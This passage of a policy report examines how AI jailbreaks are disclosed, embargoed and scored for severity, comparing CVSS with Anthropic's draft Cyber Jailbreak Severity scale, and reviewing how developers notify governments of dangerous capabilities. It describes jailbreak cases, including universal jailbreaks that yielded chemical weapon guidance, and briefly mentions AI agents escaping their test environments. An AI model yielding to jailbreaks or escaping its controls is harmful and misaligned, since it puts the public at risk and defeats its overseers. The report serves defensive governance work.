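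This leaves an embargo without a clear end. The European deadline for the final report has the same weakness. Its 14 days start only when a fix or mitigation is available, although the national team can ask for an interim report. The developer and the government would have to define "repaired" in numbers, for example as the share of attempts that the safeguard must stop and the share of harmless requests that it may block. They would also need to change CERT/CC's approach, which is to publish after a fixed period whatever happens, for cases where the method remains dangerous.

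Repairs are harder to measure in AI models than in ordinary software because the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. Suppose a new classifier stops 99% of attempts, about the rate Anthropic reported for its June repair, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Monitoring may catch that person sooner, so the practical risk could be much lower. Still, a claim that an attack worked or has been fixed means little without a count of attempts and successes. Longpre and Appel recommend in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that reports state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts.

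Flaws also spread differently. The router's flaw affects its manufacturer and others that use the same code, while a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on a competitor's. In August 2026 Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, described a test of four frontier models in which combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them. If several developers share a weakness, the first to announce a repair may point attackers towards the others. Waiting until the slowest developer is ready avoids this but leaves more time for the secret to leak. CERT/CC has long experience with flaws that affect many vendors, so the existing routine can partly handle this difficulty.

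Publishing a jailbreak brings fewer benefits and more danger than publishing a software flaw. Router owners need the public notice because they have to install the patch, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install. An attacker who reads the details can also try the prompt on every other model, including downloaded copies that no developer can repair. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. They propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has repaired the flaw or a reasonable period has passed, while keeping the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. The public would then learn how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies respond, which is most of what outsiders need to know.

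### A common form and somewhere to send it

In March 2025, Longpre, Appel and their colleagues proposed adapting software flaw disclosure to AI. They designed a standard "AI Flaw Report" that covers the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the company policy it violates. Developers would offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone able to help, including companies that build products on the affected model.

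The group then compared 12 current reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Only three systems let people report anonymously. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI, had 53. Most systems collected little more than the model's name, although developers said they also need the version, the mode and how the person reached the model, such as through a website or another company's app. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may share the flaw.

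Their answer is a free online tool, also called FLARE-AI, which they released in July 2026. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool refers the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. Otherwise the reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The tool turns the answers into a machine-readable report and suggests recipients. It keeps no copy on a central server, because such a server would be an attractive target for attackers.

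One of those recipients is CERT/CC, so *FLARE-AI* builds on an existing institution, whereas the 2025 proposal called for a new one. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the reports enter the platform CERT/CC uses for ordinary software flaws. CERT/CC's experts and a sister team for AI security review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers, which list flaws in AI models in the same catalogue as other software flaws.

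It is too early to tell how much this will help. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the tool at launch as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws and suggested improvements, but there are no results yet on whether people report more flaws or companies fix them faster. More reports could make matters worse for a while. Participants in a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026) said that AI-driven discovery was already adding to the work of checking and fixing software flaws, and CERT/CC turns down valid reports when it is short of time.

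FLARE-AI also cannot make developers respond to a report by a certain date, and it does not prepare the filings that regulators such as the EU AI Office require. It could supply a ladder's standard first notice and a way to send it to several recipients at once, but developers and governments would have to agree on the tiers, deadlines and responses themselves.

### Closed channels and self-graded severity

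A good reporting form is of little use if developers don't want the reports. Gleave and Barton-Cooper found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them from whatever disclosure programmes they had. SpaceXAI suggests using its email address for safety matters instead. Barton-Cooper had tried this in October 2025, when he sent a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

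Google's AI bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting attacks that steal data, alter a victim's account or extract a model's weights, but not for reporting harmful content. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) asks people to report such content through the feedback button inside each product. The button records the model version and the context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". In the programme rules, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google also says that a reward programme is not "the right format" for such issues.

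The point about context is sound, as it matches what developers told Longpre and colleagues, but a form can ask for the model version. There is also a case against paying for each jailbreak when researchers can keep producing new ones, but Google could accept detailed reports without paying for them. The feedback button was designed for millions of ordinary complaints and is a poor way to warn a company that its model helps with chemical weapons. When Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried it, they could label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe", but they could not explain the method behind it, received no acknowledgement and could not follow the case. They also dispute that repairs have to be slow, since some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

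Existing bounties for jailbreaks often come with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids researchers to talk about what they find. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an earlier invitation-only programme for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field. Its current programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Under such terms, a researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor, and the terms don't clearly allow the researcher to warn the government. CERT/CC's embargo also keeps flaws secret, but it ends after 45 days.

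Anthropic shows that a developer can do without these terms. After the June dispute it opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, and it covers only one model and one kind of harm. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that government pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber than about chemical and biological weapons. There may be a better reason too. Companies can patch software after an attack method leaks, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon. That justifies strict secrecy about prompts and answers, but not stopping a researcher from warning a government or another affected company.

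Anthropic's general bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, but it gives an email address where people outside the company's weapons programme can report them. It is less clear whether the policy's safe harbour and three-day acknowledgement apply to those reports.

Developers also decide how serious each report is, often by criteria they don't publish. They have an incentive to grade low, because a successful universal jailbreak undermines the claim that a model withstood outside testing. Lawyers may also advise them to grade low, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone suing the company. Anthropic's draft severity scale is a first step toward common criteria, but each developer would still be grading reports about its own models. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent expert to hear appeals. If a developer overrode the expert, its leadership would have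 to approve the decision and the company would include it in published statistics, so that repeated undergrading would be visible.

For the longer term they propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and hold all of them to a limited embargo while the developers make repairs. With simultaneous notice, officials would not have learned about Amazon's finding on an unrelated phone call. The embargo would also include a party with the power to restrict a model, which CERT/CC's process has never had to do. An emergency order reveals that a flaw exists. When Fable 5 was shut down on June 12, the public learned that it had a weakness someone considered serious, and Anthropic publicly described the technique the same day. Before joining such an embargo, a government would have to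 agree which measures it could take quietly and how serious a finding must be before it breaks the embargo.

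## How can the severity of a jailbreak be scored?

Since 2005, the software industry has had a common scale for rating security flaws from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Security teams use it widely and readily understand its scores. Anthropic modeled Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) on it, and published CJS as a draft scale from 0 to 4 in July 2026, shortly after Fable 5 returned. Unlike CVSS, which rates the flaw itself, CJS rates how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. That addition shrinks as other tools improve, and two parties can disagree about its size even after reading the same evidence.

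### How CVSS produces a number

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its base score covers how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much damage a successful attack does. The score is the same wherever the software is used. In version 3.1, released in 2019, the scorer answers eight questions. Seven answers have a numerical value, and the other decides which formula applies.

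Log4Shell is a convenient example because Anthropic also uses it as one. It is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of Java programs use to keep logs, and it became public in December 2021. An attacker who got a certain line of text into the log could make the server fetch and run the attacker's code.

| Question | Answer for Log4Shell | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From where can someone attack? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
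| Does the attack need special conditions? | No | 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 |
| Must a user do something, such as click a link? | No | 0.85 |
| Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Yes | Chooses the formula |
| How much secret data can leak? | All of it | 0.56 |
| How much data can the attacker alter? | All of it | 0.56 |
| Can the attacker shut the system down? | Yes, completely | 0.56 |

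The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the three kinds of damage: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915.
2. Convert the result into an impact score. For damage that spreads, the formula is 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05.
3. Multiply the four answers about access to get an exploitability score: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.
4. Add the two scores and multiply by 1.08, again because the damage spreads: 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89) = 10.73. The scale stops at 10, so Log4Shell scores 10.0.

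If the damage stayed inside the flawed component, the impact would be 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87 and the last multiplication would not apply. The sum would be 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical, so Log4Shell would be critical either way.

FIRST chose constants such as 7.52 only to make the formula roughly reproduce its experts' ranking of flaws. In version 4.0, published in November 2023, it replaced the formula with a lookup table based more directly on expert judgement. To build the table, FIRST sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups. Small adjustments then separate the flaws within a group.

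Version 4.0 also replaced the question about spreading damage with separate ratings for the flawed system and for any "subsequent system" that the attack reaches. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* rates the loss of secrets from a subsequent system as high if the attacker gets all of them, or only some restricted information whose disclosure does direct, serious harm.

### Why a severe flaw may not be a risky one

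Severity is the damage a flaw allows if someone uses it. Risk also depends on whether anyone will use it and what it would give them access to. A flaw in a program that only three people run can still score 10.0, the maximum, on CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article by a specialist in managing software flaws, describes how organisations spent years confusing severity with risk. It cites research published by the ACM, a computing society, which found that using CVSS severity alone to choose which flaws to fix was no better than picking them at random. CVSS can still describe the damage fairly, even if it is a poor predictor of which flaws are dangerous in practice.

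Security teams have since added other measures. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, teams using EPSS 3.0 could cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The US cyber defence agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. It now uses a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which leads to an action instead of a number.

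Log4Shell's severity and likelihood of exploitation were both high. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* gives its EPSS score on February 11, 2024, more than two years after its disclosure, as 97.6%, higher than 99.998% of published flaws. But many flaws with critical CVSS scores are never attacked.

In an escalation ladder, a severity score can be enough to open a case but shouldn't be the only basis for what happens next. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbroken customer service chatbot with a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems. The technique may be identical, but the agent can do far more damage. If both systems belong to customers of the same developer, the developer can give the technique a single score but has to advise each customer differently.

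### The four axes of CJS

CJS uses four questions to assess a jailbreak. The first two concern what an attacker gains from it, and the other two how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What the scorer asks | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
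| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much skill and effort turn the known technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

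Scores for capability gain range from 0 to 4. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) places techniques that a red team could find with standard effort between the extremes of discoverability.

The capability gain axis concerns skill at hacking, while the ease of weaponization axis concerns skill at handling language models. A short text posted online that makes a model explain attacks from any introductory textbook is easy to weaponize because anyone can paste it, but professionals gain nothing from it. A jailbreak that takes a specialist a week of delicate prompting is hard to weaponize, but it could score high on capability gain if it produces a working attack on a bank's payment system.

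Unreliable answers lower the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, an attacker still needs an expert to find the three. Anthropic reasons that the attacker must then supply the judgement the model was supposed to replace.

The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: none or informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell reports that one example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, rates CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

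Two rules can override the sum. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, simple or well known it is. This rule keeps officials and developers from treating every embarrassing output as an emergency. But once the gain reaches one point, the other three scores count in full, so a broad, simple and public technique could rise several levels because of a small advantage. Distinguishing no gain from a small gain may therefore be the most important judgment in the system, and it is also one of the hardest to make.

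The other rule makes the calculated level a floor. Scorers may raise the final level if they think that the calculation understates the danger, but they can never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it, and the list is open-ended:

- A single output is serious enough to require action by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no repair in prospect, because the jailbreak exploits an ability that is basic to the model.
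- The jailbreak becomes materially more dangerous in combination with other unrepaired ones.

A one-way rule suits a safety scale because it prevents a developer from arguing for a lower level after the event once the total is high. But a developer that wants a lower level can still argue that some of the four scores should be lower.

None of the axes records whether attackers are already using the technique. Yet when Anthropic first outlined the scale, its example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that attackers were actively using to devastate power grids or banks. A scorer could raise the level for active use under the open-ended list, but CISA's experience with CVSS suggests recording active use separately. A ladder could then call for a stronger response to a medium jailbreak that criminals are using than to one that only a researcher knows about.

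### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic tests its scale on an imaginary jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell. Suppose first that this happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw. The capability gain is high because the attacker gets a secret way into a huge number of servers. The technique may score zero for breadth if it works only on this flaw. The scorer could still raise the final level, because Anthropic considers a discovery like Log4Shell serious enough by itself to justify this.

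Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets essentially the same answer. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker learns nothing useful. The capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

CVSS still rightly gives Log4Shell a score of 10.0, because a server running the old version of Log4j is as easy to break into as it was in 2021. The server's owner needs that score to decide whether to patch. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know what the restriction would keep from attackers. Restricting a model today would keep nothing about Log4Shell from them.

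A CJS score therefore goes out of date. It means little without its date and a list of the tools the scorer used for comparison, and a ladder would need a rule for rescoring old findings. Findings can also become more serious. If a confidential technique leaks, its discoverability goes from zero to the maximum overnight, even though neither the model nor the technique has changed.

A moving baseline can hide a gradual rise in risk, a problem sometimes called "risk creep". Suppose every new model is slightly better at hacking than the best widely available one. A jailbreak of each new model adds little to what attackers already have, so every score is low. After ten such steps, attackers have far more dangerous tools, but no score was ever high enough to require action. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would show the overall rise. But it would eventually put almost every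 jailbreak at the top of the scale, so the scores would not help rank them.

The Frontier Model Forum has met the same problem in setting capability thresholds. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) left the choice of baseline open and suggested that the industry might benefit from a common approach. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) still described setting and evaluating cyber thresholds as challenging. One workable compromise is to use the moving baseline to decide how to respond to a particular jailbreak, and to compare models against a fixed baseline perhaps once a year to see how far the whole field has moved.

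The moving baseline also makes one company's score depend on its competitors' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, compared four frontier models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Scorers would have to agree whether to count a jailbroken Grok as an existing tool. Counting it means that one company's weak safeguards make a jailbreak of a better-protected model look less serious. Leaving it out exaggerates what attackers gain, since they can buy similar help elsewhere for $300. Counting it seems more honest, provided that the Grok jailbreak gets its own score and response.

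### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

CNAS published a different set of four axes on June 26, a few days before Anthropic outlined its own. Two of the CNAS axes resemble parts of CJS. "Unlocks" describes how dangerous the released content is and whether people could get it elsewhere, and "diffusion" describes how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The diffusion axis distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing the finished prompt, which is useful because far more people can paste a prompt than follow a research paper.

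"Universality" is wider than breadth in CJS, which counts only cyber tasks. A jailbreak gets the top rating if it works in several fields, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. CNAS cites "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT jailbreak that people could add to almost any forbidden request.

The last CNAS axis, "depth", has no direct equivalent in CJS. It distinguishes between jailbreaks that work for a single answer, those that hold through a conversation, and those that keep working while an agent carries out a long task. In June, UK AISI's work on Fable 5 progressed from single answers to malicious actions in several steps. A CJS scorer might capture some of that change under breadth or capability gain, but it would be obvious on the depth axis.

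CNAS's four axes are meant for a government body to use in its assessment, and they have no points or levels. This avoids false precision, but two officials could describe a jailbreak the same way on all four axes and still disagree about whether it is an emergency.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common rating scale in November 2026. The scale is modelled on CVSS and covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to the first three CJS axes. Anthropic had named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as its drafting partners, and the Forum also includes OpenAI and Meta. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, and neither is any government. The absence of governments matters more for an escalation ladder, because officials have no obligation to accept a scale that the companies wrote for themselves.

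Two further scales cover things that CJS omits. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, scores a jailbreak higher if it works on more models and on models from more companies. Someone coordinating repairs across the industry needs to know how widely a jailbreak works. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security weaknesses, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which was at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it. AIVSS also covers agents that pursue the wrong goals and tampering with training data.

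Some benchmarks measure how easily a model breaks. The v0.5 benchmark in MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calculates a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety in normal use and under attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance for chemical weapons requests was 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Officials can use such figures to see which models need attention, but not to determine how severe a newly reported jailbreak is, because a model that breaks only once in a thousand attempts may still give away very dangerous information when it does.

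### Scoring the June jailbreak

The jailbreak that Amazon reported in June 2026 is a good test of CJS because the two sides described it so differently. The scores below are illustrative and unofficial, and are based on their public accounts.

| Axis | If Anthropic was right | If officials were right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: every other model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration | Close to 4: the technique opened up the full cyber skill of Mythos 5 |
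| Breadth | Low: it found known, minor flaws in a particular body of code | High: it worked for cyber tasks in general |
| Ease of weaponization | Medium: the request was simple, but the attacker still had most of the work to do | High: the request was simple and the model did the work |
| Discoverability | 0 while Amazon kept it private, high after June 12 | The same |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

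The dispute is almost entirely about capability gain. A scorer who accepted Anthropic's evidence would stop at the first axis, while one who accepted the officials' view would place the jailbreak near the top of the scale. The exact level would depend partly on whether the technique was still secret. Anthropic made the technique public on the day of the order, but it may have deserved a high discoverability score from the start, because it amounted to asking the model to fix flaws in some code.

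CJS is closer to Anthropic's argument in June, which relied on comparison with weaker models, than to the officials' concern about what the model could do without its safeguards. It can address that concern only if somebody tries the technique on harder tasks before scoring the gain as zero. The standing government process that CNAS proposes would also reproduce variants of the attack. An agreement could go further and specify the tasks and number of attempts in advance, so that a developer can't get a zero by testing very little.

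The exploit demonstration also shows a tension between CJS and Anthropic's other rules. Along with the draft scale, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", a category above the mostly defensive tasks in the safety margin. Amazon's technique therefore reached something the safeguards should have stopped, even though it gave attackers nothing new. These two judgments are consistent because Anthropic blocks exploit writing as a precaution. But an official who saw only the list would have had good reason to think the breach was serious.

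It is also unclear whether officials could have raised a score of zero at their own discretion. The instruction to stop scoring suggests that they could not, in which case one contested number decides the jailbreak's level. If they could, any suspicion about hidden abilities would be enough to move a harmless jailbreak to a higher level.

### Who scores, and would two scorers agree?

Under the present draft, Anthropic grades jailbreaks of its own models. Resilient Cyber accepts that the frontier developers are sensible choices to write the first version, but warns that a scale they own would have the same credibility problem as software vendors grading their own flaws. The article recommends an independent body such as OWASP. Its author has an interest in that recommendation as a founding member of AIVSS, but the argument doesn't depend on that affiliation. *A Safety and Security Framework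 for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would instead have NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set common hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards they need. A government that can define these levels could presumably also help score jailbreaks.

Neither the developer nor the government is an ideal judge of severity, because developers lose business if a score is high and officials face blame if they ignore a warning. In June, officials were also already on poor terms with the company involved. But the developer usually has the logs and knows how the safeguards work, and government testers may have classified knowledge of what attackers want. It would make sense for both to score each serious finding before either sees the other's result.

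A developer and a government would often disagree about a jailbreak's severity, if CVSS is any guide. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, by Wunder and colleagues, found that 68% of 59 people gave different severity ratings when they scored the same software flaws a second time. If people can't reliably reproduce their own ratings with detailed definitions and years of practice, two institutions with opposing interests are unlikely to do better with a new scale, especially if it relies on phrases as vague as "significantly accelerates domain experts".

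A CVSS score normally comes with a short code that records the answer to every question, so anyone can see where two scorers differ. CJS could do the same. If each side had shared its four numbers in June, they would have seen within minutes that they needed to test capability gain and could leave the rest for later. For a ladder, knowing where the scorers differ may be more valuable than the final level. The parties could also agree that a named third party will repeat the disputed test if their levels differ by two or more.

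### What it means to add the scores

The numbers on each axis are ordinal, meaning they rank jailbreaks but don't measure how far apart they are. A capability gain of 4 is worse than a gain of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Adding such numbers can produce rankings that depend on which numbers were arbitrarily assigned to each level.

Renumbering the steps on one axis can reverse the ranking of two jailbreaks, even though the jailbreaks and the order of the steps stay the same. For example, a jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other three axes has a total of 6. Another that scores 2 for capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization and 1 for discoverability has a total of 7, so it looks more serious. If the five steps of capability gain are renumbered from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 2, 5, 8, the first jailbreak's total rises to 8 while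 the second's stays at 7.

*Towards Improving CVSS*, a 2018 paper from the Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC, criticised CVSS on similar grounds. FIRST later had experts compare groups of flaws directly, which avoids some of the difficulty.

Adding points in CJS makes sense under one interpretation of the scale, which Anthropic calls "logarithmic in spirit". If every point on every axis multiplies the danger by the same factor, adding points is equivalent to multiplying dangers. With a factor of three, a jailbreak with two more points would be nine times as serious. But this requires the step from one target to several to matter exactly as much as a step in expertise, and nobody has evidence for that yet.

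An easier approach would be to stop adding up points for the cases that matter most. Experts from companies and governments could instead score each of a few dozen sample jailbreaks as a whole, decide which ones justify an emergency response, and adjust the scoring table until it reproduces their decisions. Agreement about specific cases is easier to check than agreement about what a point means.

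### Ways to get the score one wants

Once a score triggers duties, developers and governments both have reasons to influence it. A developer can lower the measured capability gain by comparing the jailbreak with stronger existing tools. It can also report one general technique as several narrow ones, each with little breadth. Scorers can counter this with the rule about jailbreaks that work together, but only if they notice that the techniques are connected.

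On the discoverability axis, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, while a public one gets the full score. A researcher who thinks a company is ignoring a serious jailbreak could therefore raise its severity score by publishing it, and the company can keep the score down by making researchers sign non-disclosure agreements. The score is accurate in both cases, because secret techniques are harder for attackers to use. Still, a ladder could use discoverability only to judge urgency and leave it out of the decision about whether to notify the government, so that officials don't hear about the most closely guarded techniques last.

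A government official who wants to restrict a model for reasons unrelated to the jailbreak could also misuse the open-ended permission to raise a score. Requiring a written explanation, which the developer could answer, would make this harder to hide.

### Biology and loss of control

CJS covers only cyber attacks, so a ladder that relied on it would have no levels for some of the most dangerous findings. Its axes are based on assumptions about hacking, so adapting it to biology would take more than changing the word "cyber" to "biological".

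A severity scale for biological weapons would have to differ from CJS, most clearly in how it scores capability gain. CJS gives high scores to jailbreaks that help experts and low scores to those that help only novices. That is reasonable for cyber attacks, because skilled attackers are numerous and can strike thousands of systems. With biological weapons, much of the fear is that a model might bring someone with modest training up to the level of the few people who could already make one, so a biological scale would have to give that kind of help a high score. It would also have to score breadth differently. CJS gives a jailbreak that works for a single vulnerability zero for breadth, but reliable instructions for a single pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe.

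Biological jailbreaks are also harder to compare with existing tools. Anthropic could ask eight models to reproduce a piece of code and see whether it ran, but no responsible laboratory will check a jailbreak by following its instructions for growing a pathogen. Scorers would have to rely on expert reviewers and tests of harmless substitutes, which have wider margins of error. Publishing the comparison would also be dangerous.

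A jailbreak score doesn't work for loss of control. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and into Hugging Face, there was no attacker to gain capabilities and no secret technique to discover. A useful scale would be based on which controls the system got past, whether it concealed its actions, how far it got before someone stopped it, and whether its operators could undo the results. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would put weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control on one government hazard scale within six months. Officials could then attach the same duties to level 3 for every subject. But each subject would still need its own criteria for level 3, and so far only cyber jailbreaks have a detailed draft.

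## When should a dangerous capability be reported before anyone is harmed?

The first sign of a dangerous capability is usually a test result that nobody outside the company has seen. Developers have published fairly detailed rules for how they will respond internally, but they have promised governments much less. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed one such test result in a stock market filing.

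### How a framework works inside a company

A frontier safety framework is a developer's own ladder, usually with four steps:

1. The developer sets a capability threshold.
2. It tests its models against the threshold during training and before release.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add the safeguards that the framework requires.
4. If the safeguards fall short, it holds the model back.

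OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous models as High or, above that, Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many real, well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release, because it could do damage from inside the company. Before release, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on the safeguards and OpenAI's leadership decides.

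Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to follow the four steps closely. The 2025 version sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic could release a model with ordinary ASL-2 protections if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds. Otherwise, the company first had to put ASL-3 safeguards in place and check that the model didn't need stronger ones.

Version 3.0, from early 2026, loosened the last two steps. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the earlier policy required set safeguards at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not provide them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, acknowledges a move away from "hard commitments" but points out that the company could always revise them, particularly if competitors made no similar promises. Anthropic now separates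 its own plans from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the vaguest rule of the three. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable". The framework gives no test score or probability of harm at which the risks become unacceptable, so an outsider can't tell when the company ought to stop.

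### What developers promise to tell governments

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety, looked for promises to notify governments about dangerous models. It found one each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and none from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. The table also includes what OpenAI and xAI published in 2026.

| Developer | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Wording |
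|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | A model needs more than ASL-2 protection | "A relevant U.S. Government entity" | None | "We will notify" |
| Google DeepMind (framework 3.0, 2025) | A model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety | "Appropriate government authorities" | None | "We aim to share", where this helps make frontier AI safer |
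| OpenAI (August 2026, for one model) | The model might be Critical for cybersecurity | "Relevant government agencies" | None | "We will work with" them on testing |
| xAI (June 2026) | The law requires a report of an incident | "The relevant authorities" | Whatever the law sets | "Will provide" a copy of the report |

Anthropic's 2025 promise was the firmest of these, but it set only one threshold for notifying officials. Once every new model needs more than ASL-2 protection, officials learn very little from each notice, and a further jump in ability doesn't trigger another. The promise may also have lapsed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has sections on industry recommendations, a safety roadmap, published Risk Reports and outside review, but none of its headings concerns notice to a government. Since a change in April, Anthropic must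 regularly brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, and the trust can request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. This strengthens internal oversight, but the trust can't warn hospitals or power companies on a government's behalf.

Google DeepMind's promise has a different weakness, which is that it applies only to risks that remain "unmitigated". If the company believes its safeguards are good enough, it has no reason to tell anyone. But officials would want to know about a dangerous capability even if the safeguards look strong, because safeguards can fail and would not stop someone who stole the weights. xAI's promise covers incidents rather than capabilities, and adds nothing to its legal duties.

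All four companies decide for themselves whether the trigger has occurred. None of their promises names an office or sets a deadline of its own, and the companies can change them. The most specific arrangement in the institute's survey came from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, which reported having a 24-hour communication protocol for each type of risk, with named contacts in the relevant government agencies. This is only the company's own account, but it shows that a developer can decide in advance whom to notify and when.

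### GPT-6 Astra: a warning within a day

OpenAI's internal tests in early August 2026 indicated that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was far better at hacking than its predecessors. On August 6 the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It said it was strengthening its safeguards and pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements.

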